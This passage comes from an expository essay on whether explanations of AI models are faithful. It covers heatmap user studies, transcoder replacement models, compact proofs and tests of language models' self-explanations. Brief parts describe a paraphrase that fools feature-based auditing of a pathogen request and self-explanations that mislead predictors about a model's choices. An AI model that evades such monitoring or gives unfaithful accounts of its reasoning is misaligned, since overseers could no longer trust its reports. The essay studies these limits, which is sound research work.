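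Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger test of whether people can learn a general rule from local explanations. Participants studied 15 images, each with the model's answer and a heatmap, in three sessions of five. After each session they had to predict the model's answers for new images without heatmaps. There were 1,150 participants, and about 240 of them counted towards the results of each of three tasks:

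- A classifier told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal.
- A classifier separated leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart.
- A classifier trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The score is participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit. An asterisk marks a significant improvement:

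| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People can therefore sometimes learn a general rule from a few local explanations. After the last session on huskies and wolves, the Grad-CAM group predicted 84% of the model's answers, compared with 63% for people without heatmaps. But the rule in this case, that the model relied on the snow, was very simple. None of the methods helped on the foxes, where the model's errors had no such obvious cause.

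### Are more faithful explanations more useful?

Colin and colleagues also scored each method's fidelity by deleting the pixels it ranked highest, much as in the tests on breast scans. Methods with better scores were not more useful to people. If anything, they were slightly less useful, and some of the methods that scored best helped people least. To explain this, Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), considers whether the models reason too differently from people, or whether heatmaps leave out too much because they show which parts of an image a model relies on but not which features it detects there.

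The results for the foxes favour the second explanation. Colin and colleagues approximated the Kolmogorov complexity of each heatmap by compressing it as a JPEG file. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but complexity did not explain the failure on foxes. The visual similarity between the regions highlighted for the two classes was a better predictor of that failure. A heatmap could be perfectly faithful about location and still be useless for predicting the model's answer. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, for example, people still don't know whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour.

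The lack of correlation is weak evidence against fidelity itself. As the breast scans showed, deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful heatmap. The six methods also produce heatmaps that differ in sharpness and detail, which could hide any effect of fidelity on people.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test with 200 participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, changing fidelity and keeping everything else the same. They drew random curves and added a peak to those in class A and a valley to those in class B. The random parts contained similar peaks and valleys, so people needed a heatmap to find the one that mattered. They told participants that an AI had classified the curves, but there was no trained model. The researchers knew the correct explanation because they had made the curves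 themselves. To reduce fidelity, they shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it covered less of the real peak or valley.

Each participant saw heatmaps of one level of fidelity, practised on 20 curves with feedback, and then predicted the class of 20 more. Guessing would give 50%:

| Overlap with the correct region | Mean accuracy | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
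| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Fidelity clearly mattered here, since heatmaps with 70% overlap were almost worthless, and reducing overlap further could do little more harm. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. It is therefore unclear whether improving a method from 85% to 100% on a scale like this helps anyone.

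Perfect fidelity was also not enough for everyone to use the explanations well. With fully correct heatmaps, some people did very well and others stayed near chance, and 31 of the 51 described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. The heatmaps showed where to look, but people had to work out for themselves that peaks meant one class and valleys the other.

Together, the two studies are stronger evidence against the metrics and the heatmap format than against fidelity. An explanation must be faithful to teach people how the model works, but it may still leave out what they need. The 70% level should not become a general pass mark, because it refers to overlap with a known region in one artificial task and is not equivalent to a deletion score of 0.7.

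### Can a simplification give understanding?

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* defends approximate explanations on the grounds that science relies on simplifications too. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. Real molecules have size and attract each other, but this makes little difference at ordinary pressures, and ignoring it makes the behaviour of a gas easier to understand. The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that simplified explanations of AI models can give understanding in the same way.

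On this view, some loss of fidelity may be harmless or even helpful. Suppose the lender's model uses years in the job, but this changes the outcome for only 2% of applicants. An explanation that mentions only debt and income describes the model incorrectly, but a reader can learn from it what decides nearly every case. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) describes a similar proposal by Kim, a "grasp-ability" test of whether an audience can use an explanation even if it is not perfectly rigorous.

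The comparison with science has a weak point. A chemist knows that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure and can switch to a better equation. An applicant in the 2% cannot do the same because, as Rudin objects, readers can't tell which cases an explanation gets wrong. Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations.

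Some evidence suggests that people do miss these limitations. In the experiment with the curves, participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct. With less faithful heatmaps, people who felt they understood the AI were no better at predicting it than those who didn't. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's decisions, including incorrect ones.

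People may also add things that the explanation never contained. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a neural network that decides whether to raise a credit card limit. Participants saw three kinds of local explanation and tried to use them to answer questions, some of which the explanations could not answer. They generally read the explanations correctly, but when the information was missing, they often invented an answer without noticing. One of the explanations was a curve showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies, and some participants took its shape as a measure of the feature's importance.

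Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because reading them correctly depends on details that the simplification hides. This undermines the idealisation defence for lay readers unless they are also told the explanation's limits. A data scientist who knows how the method works is closer to the chemist's position, although Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which data scientists also misused interpretability tools.

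### Layers, answers on request and stated limits

One way to ease the trade-off is to give people a short explanation first and let them open more detailed ones. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes such layers as a design requirement but does not test them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding a model's weights until someone asks for them, but they do not test this either.

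*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) comes closer to testing whether layers help. Ten people worked through three explanations one after another, and ten others got all three together. Two of the explanations described the model as a whole and the third described a single prediction. However, the study was designed to measure usability and satisfaction, and the LIMEtree pilot shows that a feeling of ease can be badly misleading. To find out whether layers help, researchers would have to check what people can predict after each explanation.

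If users could get answers on request, they would not need to see the whole explanation. *LIMEtree* argues that a surrogate tree can be as deep as fidelity requires, because a user who asks "what if the ball were not there?" needs only one answer from it. But participants in the pilot study saw a printed tree, and the study did not test this kind of conversation. Users also have to ask the right question. If the lender's model penalises an ethnic group, an applicant who asks only about debt and income will get faithful answers but won't learn about the penalty.

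Xuan and colleagues tried explanations on request with their nine interviewees, first through a dashboard and then through a chatbot that picked a suitable explanation for each question. Neither reliably corrected existing misunderstandings, so they built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When someone draws a conclusion that the current explanation cannot support, the Navigator states what the explanation covers, says why the conclusion does not follow, and offers another explanation that answers the question. In an online study with 316 participants, the Navigator significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, for both attributions and curves.

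This is the best evidence so far that telling people where an explanation applies can help them. But it concerns the kind of question an explanation can answer, not how often the answer is wrong. Someone may know exactly what a surrogate rule is for and still not know that it fails for 30% of declined applicants. None of these experiments tested whether people can use such an error rate.

The message about unusual apartments suggests that a warning about a specific case can work. But the researchers chose those apartments because they knew the model would get them wrong. A lender would have to detect such cases automatically, perhaps with the second model that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose for spotting outliers. That model would miss some of them.

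## Can the internals of large neural networks be explained with global fidelity?

A language model is also a classifier, but a very large one. It reads a prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, so the classes are tokens and the instances are all possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, so nobody can check an explanation by running the model on all of them.

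The standard is stricter if the classes are whole answers, because the explanation must then predict every token the model writes. An explanation that predicts each token correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would predict a complete 100-token answer correctly only about 37% of the time.

Researchers who study large networks usually want an explanation to describe a network's mechanism as well as match its outputs, and matching the outputs does not guarantee that the mechanism is right. One calculator might add two-digit numbers by carrying digits, and another by looking up each sum in a table. Their answers are identical, but changing one table entry would make one sum wrong, while changing the carrying rule would make thousands wrong. An explanation faithful to the mechanism has to predict the effects of such internal changes.

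### A readable stand-in for part of the model

A language model's neurons are hard to read because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Each layer of a typical model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic kept the attention blocks but replaced the MLPs with a more readable "cross-layer transcoder" trained to imitate them. A transcoder has its own artificial neurons, called features, and many of them respond to one recognisable concept. The largest transcoder had millions of features, of which only about a hundred were active at each token.

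Features in layer ℓ read the model's internal state *x*^ℓ and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

*a*^ℓ = JumpReLU(*W*ₑₙ꜀^ℓ *x*^ℓ)

*ŷ*^ℓ = Σ over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of *W*^(ℓ′→ℓ) *a*^ℓ′

Here *a*^ℓ lists how active the features are, *ŷ*^ℓ is the imitation of the MLP's output, the *W*s are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets small values to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the real output and the imitation, plus a penalty on active features.

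Substituting these imitations for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. It runs on any prompt, so it is an attempt at global fidelity in the whole-model sense. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. To leave out easy tokens, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher. However, the test is lenient in that it ignores the probabilities of every token but the top one.

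The imitation was fairly close at each layer, with an average normalised error of about 11.5%. But each layer of the replacement receives the slightly wrong output of the layers before it, so the errors compound. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, the error at each layer was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

### What do the error terms hide?

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues built a local replacement model. They ran the original on the prompt, recorded the gap between each MLP's real output *y* and its imitation *ŷ*, and added the gap back as a fixed error term:

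*ŷ* + (*y* − *ŷ*) = *y*

The local replacement also freezes the attention pattern, meaning how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the model's internal state. It then reproduces the original model's internal states and output exactly. But a transcoder with no features would pass the same test, because the error terms would supply everything. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features explain the answer.

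A useful measure of an explanation is how much of the model's answer depends on error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw each explanation as a graph, with arrows showing how tokens, features and error terms affect each other and the output. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph doesn't explain where their influence comes from. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens and the other 39% to error terms. On a prompt that disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, and the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

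Frozen attention leaves another gap. When the model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B and to a feature active on the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention.

The graphs are also too large to read in full. Pruning one of them from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than error terms.

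Changing a feature's activity in both the local replacement and the original model is a better test of the mechanism. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. A local replacement can therefore match the original exactly on a prompt and still respond differently to an internal change.

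Transcoders may also leave out steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model of logical operations whose true mechanism was known. The transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps that gave the same output, and the penalty on active features could encourage this. If a language model got from "Dallas" to "Austin" by way of "Texas", a transcoder's explanation might show only a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary.

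### Have replacement models improved?

Work from 2026 has addressed several of these weaknesses, though it uses measures of progress other than the 50% match rate. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language model internals, the OpenMOSS group has added readable attention components to circuit tracing. Its "complete replacement models" run on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and their graphs show attention components alongside transcoder features.

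A more surprising result comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), who in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active of the model's own neurons in each MLP and trained a small linear correction to their combined output. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, a replacement model built from these pruned MLPs matched the original's predictions more closely than one built from transcoders, even though the pruned MLPs approximated each layer less accurately. They found the same pattern in other models, measuring closeness by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens and so covers every class.

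Better imitation of each layer therefore does not guarantee a better match for the whole model. The comparison may favour the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, while standard transcoder training targets the layers' outputs. Neurons are also worse than transcoder features at representing narrow concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature for a phrase responded most strongly to text containing that phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

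Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether training a transcoder twice produces the same features. When the transcoder had about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those closely resembled single neurons in the original model. When it had a million features, only about 22,000 had a match. Features that change from run to run are poor candidates for the model's real mechanism. The paper's claim that only neuron-like features recur is too strong, since about half of the 22,000 did not resemble any single neuron.

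Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid a stand-in and split up the model's own weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

*W* ≈ Σ *U*_c *V*_cᵀ

Each part responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. The parts are trained so that only a few are necessary on any given prompt, and removing any combination of the others leaves the output nearly unchanged.

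Local explanations can be combined into a global one if any set of parts that includes those a prompt needs is sufficient for that prompt. For example, if one prompt needs parts A and B and another needs B and C, a network with A, B and C works on both. Local replacement models cannot be combined this way because their error terms are specific to a single prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues report a better trade-off between the number of active parts and accuracy than cross-layer transcoders achieve, but they tested a model with only four layers and 67 million parameters. Their training searches for the most damaging combinations of removals without checking all of them, so it does not guarantee that the condition holds on every prompt.

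### Do simplified models stay faithful on new inputs?

Friedman and colleagues reported in 2023 that simplified models can match a network on familiar data and diverge from it on new data. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for transcoders, since even one with no error on its training data might have learned a different function and could be badly wrong on unfamiliar prompts.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested transcoders and similar tools on paraphrases in five open language models. In one example, the most active features for a sentence about growing a pathogen concerned dangerous cultures. After a synonym swap, they concerned workplace culture, so an auditor relying on these features would have approved a request that should have been refused. For the transcoders of Gemma 2 2B, the 20 most active features before and after a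 one-word swap had an average overlap equivalent to about 15 shared features. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to the equivalent of about nine.

These changes alone do not show that the features are unfaithful, because the model's own computation may have changed too. GPT-2, an older model, changed its most likely next token for 21% of the one-word swaps. So Ladner and Althoff also measured the gap between each layer and its stand-in. They built a continuous region around an input's internal state to cover its paraphrases, and calculated an upper limit on the gap across that region. They separately searched for bad cases to see how large the gap can actually get. In GPT-2, both figures rose in later layers, so the decline in fidelity was not just a result of a cautious upper limit.

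Training a stand-in with this test in mind reduced the guaranteed limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. The method handles one layer at a time and does not yet scale to a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers guarantees about internal mechanisms in pretrained models, also within a limited neighbourhood of an input. Both methods cover more than individually tested prompts, but not all possible prompts.

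### Proving a bound over all inputs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove statements about every input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. A short explanation fits all of these models. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies the numbers it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest one.

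A compact proof turns this explanation into a program that reads a model's weights and calculates a number *b* such that

accuracy over all inputs ≥ *b*

Wherever the explanation leaves part of the model undescribed, the program uses the worst case, so a poor explanation can produce a weak guarantee but not a false one. At one extreme, the program runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs and gets the exact accuracy. At the other, it does no computation and guarantees only that accuracy is at least zero.

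One of the proofs in between works as follows:

1. Split the model into the part that sets the attention weights, the part that copies numbers, and a direct path from the last number to the output.
2. Show that if the model is right on certain simple sequences, it is also right on every mixture of them. A simple sequence contains the largest number, the last number and at most one other value.
3. Check only the simple sequences, assuming the worst possible order of the numbers.

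The number of cases now grows with the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power. Other proofs use more of the explanation to avoid even these checks. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Check only the simple sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the explanation to avoid checking them all | 70.2% | 2 million |
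| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

Because of the explanation, the first shortcut reduced the computation by a factor of about four million while lowering the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next 16-fold reduction lowered it by another 25 points. The last two rows show that a weak guarantee can also result from a clumsy proof. Better explanations still helped. Among proofs that simplified the attention weights in the same way, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models closer to the simplified description.

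These proofs concern accuracy, so a model that made many mistakes would get a low guarantee no matter how well researchers understood it. But the method allows other scores, and researchers could in principle use it to prove how often a model agrees with its explanation.

Two later studies extended the approach to networks with MLPs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers *a* and *b* and give the remainder after division by 59. They found that the MLP approximates an integral:

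∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here φ runs from −π to π, *c* is a possible answer, and *k* is one of a few frequencies that the network has learned. The result is largest when *c* is the correct remainder. Each neuron supplies one of the rectangles that together approximate the area under the curve. This let Yip and colleagues bound the MLP's error on all inputs using computation proportional to its number of parameters. To count a bound as useful, they required only that it be smaller than the quantity being estimated.

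In the other study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to help choose between explanations of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Two conflicting explanations had already been published, and they could not get a useful guarantee from either. With their own, more complete explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to test every input. The weaker results for the other networks suggest that the explanation does not fit all of them.

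Depth is a major obstacle to scaling up, because worst-case errors can multiply from layer to layer. If a layer can stretch a difference in its input by a factor of up to *K*, then

error after the layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error

With *K* = 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the upper limit on the error after 20 layers is over 10,000. With *K* = 1, it is 0.2. The actual errors may partly cancel, but a proof cannot assume this without an explanation of why they do.

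*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this inequality to construct proofs automatically from learned features, so that researchers would not have to write one by hand for each model. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful limits within single MLP layers but not for the whole model. *BlockCert* (2025) derives a limit for entire language models, but it relies on assumptions about how much each block can amplify differences and on errors measured on sample inputs. It does not claim a guarantee for every input.

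The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, doubts that such proofs will ever cover large models. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" and proposes heuristic explanations instead. Giving up worst-case proof could keep the limits from growing so quickly, but the result would no longer be guaranteed for every input.

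### Can language models explain themselves?

People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, which works for models of any size and requires no access to their internals. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these self-explanations help an observer predict the model's other answers. The study used 1,000 pairs of similar questions from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Every question had two possible answers.

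For each pair, a model answered the first question and explained its answer. Another language model, the predictor, then had to guess the first model's answer to the second question, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanations remove, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models and averaged the results over five predictors. All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

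But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

The test also covers only outputs. An explanation could help predict a model's answers without describing how it reached them. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of the mechanism using questions that normally take two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. If the model's explanation mentioned Ingmar Bergman, they used a decoding method to search for Bergman in its internal states. Across four small and medium-sized models, they found the step named in the explanation for 48% to 69%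 of the questions the model answered correctly. The decoding method could miss a step that was there, and finding a step does not prove that the model used it.

Even a perfect gain in the predictive test would show only local fidelity. The two questions in a pair differ in at most two features, so two heart patients described by nine features would share at least seven. An explanation could improve predictions for every such pair but not for patients who differ in more features, let alone for unrelated prompts.

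Asking more distant questions would not be enough to make this a global test, because predicting the answers would require knowledge the explanation was never meant to contain. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that ranks a hummingbird as heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the same model would give a pea and a dollar bill the same weight, an observer must also know what weight it would give the bill. A wrong prediction could therefore come from missing information about the model's other estimates, even if the original explanation was faithful.
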